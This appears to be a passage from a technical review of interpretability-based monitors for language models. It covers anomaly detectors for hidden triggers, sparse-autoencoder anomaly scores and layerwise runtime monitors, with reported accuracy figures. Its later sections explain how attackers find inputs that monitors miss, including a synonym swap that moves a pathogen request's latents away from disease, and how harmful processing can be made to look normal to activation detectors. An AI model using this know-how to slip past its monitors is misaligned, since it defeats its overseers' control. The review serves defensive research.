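Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names of each kind. They fitted detectors on easy questions with four of the normal names and tested them on hard questions with other names. This made most tasks harder for the detectors, often much harder. One of the better methods, which had the advantage of seeing the test inputs without labels, averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks.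 Johnston and colleagues think the methods may suit low-stakes uses but are not ready for high-stakes ones.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that examines the model's weights instead of its activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records how the loss on a new input and on trusted examples varies from copy to copy. If the model handles the two in similar ways, the losses should rise and fall together, so the method flags the input when the correlation is low. It detected several kinds of hidden trigger in language models with AUROCs of at least 0.98, but it requires running every new input through many copies of the model.

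Dictionaries offer a cheaper warning sign, because an unfamiliar activation may be hard to reconstruct or may activate unusual latents. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two in one score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the dictionary's training data, $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is how often it was active in training. A latent adds nothing if it was active half the time, and about nine times its strength if it was active once in 10,000 times.

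The team tested the score on a small model trained only on children's stories without typing errors. When half the words contained an error, the average score rose from 528 to 569. When 20% of words did, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so a threshold would either miss many passages with errors or flag many clean ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks activated more latents than failed ones, but that comparison gives little evidence about false alarms because it did not include ordinary conversations.

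Tests on images suggest how many unfamiliar inputs such a detector might miss. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's latents with the average for its predicted category. For one model, the method's AUROC averaged 0.924 across eight sets of unfamiliar images, higher than that of seven other methods. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 26% of unfamiliar ones.

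All these detectors need a definition of normal, so the choice of reference data matters here too. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that measures how activations change from layer to layer and abstains when the changes differ too much from those in calibration data. If that data contained only web text, such a monitor might abstain on most conversations. Calibrating it on chats would make it abstain on fewer of them, but any attacks in the calibration data could then count as normal.

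### Users who choose their inputs to cause failures

No fixed sample can provide a reliable value of $W$ when an attacker is searching for inputs on which a monitor fails, because sampling assumes that future inputs resemble past ones. If the monitor fails on one in a million of the prompts an attacker could generate, three million random attempts would give the attacker a 95% chance of finding a failure, and feedback could make the search much faster. Once someone shares a successful prompt, an input that was absent from the test may become common within hours.

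The attacker may not need to look for rare inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested whether a dictionary's 20 most active latents stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In one example, the most active latents for a request about cultivating a pathogen were about disease, but after one word was replaced with a synonym, they were about workplace culture. A monitor that relied on the disease latents would have let the reworded request through.

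| Dictionary | Overlap after changing one word | Overlap after rewriting the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |

These are averages over layers, and an overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 latents stayed the same. Some of the changes in latents may accurately reflect changes in the model rather than a fault in the dictionary, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements.

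A proven guarantee covers every input in a stated set, including any an attacker would choose from that set. Ladner and Althoff calculated upper limits on a dictionary's reconstruction error for whole regions of activations around a sentence. Training one GPT-2 dictionary for this purpose lowered the limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 latents could be proven to stay active. The regions come from the activations of known paraphrases at a single layer, because verification does not yet scale to the full model. Real attackers can also do much more than replace words with synonyms.

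A pragmatic approach is to include attackers in the test. A company can pay people to break the current system, give them feedback, add what they find to the training data and repeat the process. This estimates how much effort an attack takes, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum failure rate. The estimate can be enough if an attack takes more effort than most attackers are willing to make, but it goes out of date as attackers get better tools.

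The Alignment Research Center proposes a stricter contest for anomaly detectors, where the defender must choose a detection method before an attacker decides how to hide a trigger in the model. If defenders reliably won, this would be better evidence than success on any fixed set of attacks. Keenan and colleagues note that attackers can already make harmful processing look normal to detectors that read activations. Their own method still worked on models altered in this way. They suggest using it alongside activation-based detectors, so that an attacker would have to evade two different kinds of check at once.

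Some uses of interpretability involve no attacker, such as detecting phone numbers that customers type into a support chat or finding out why a model replies in the wrong language. For these uses, the right test is a large random sample of traffic, repeated as the traffic changes.
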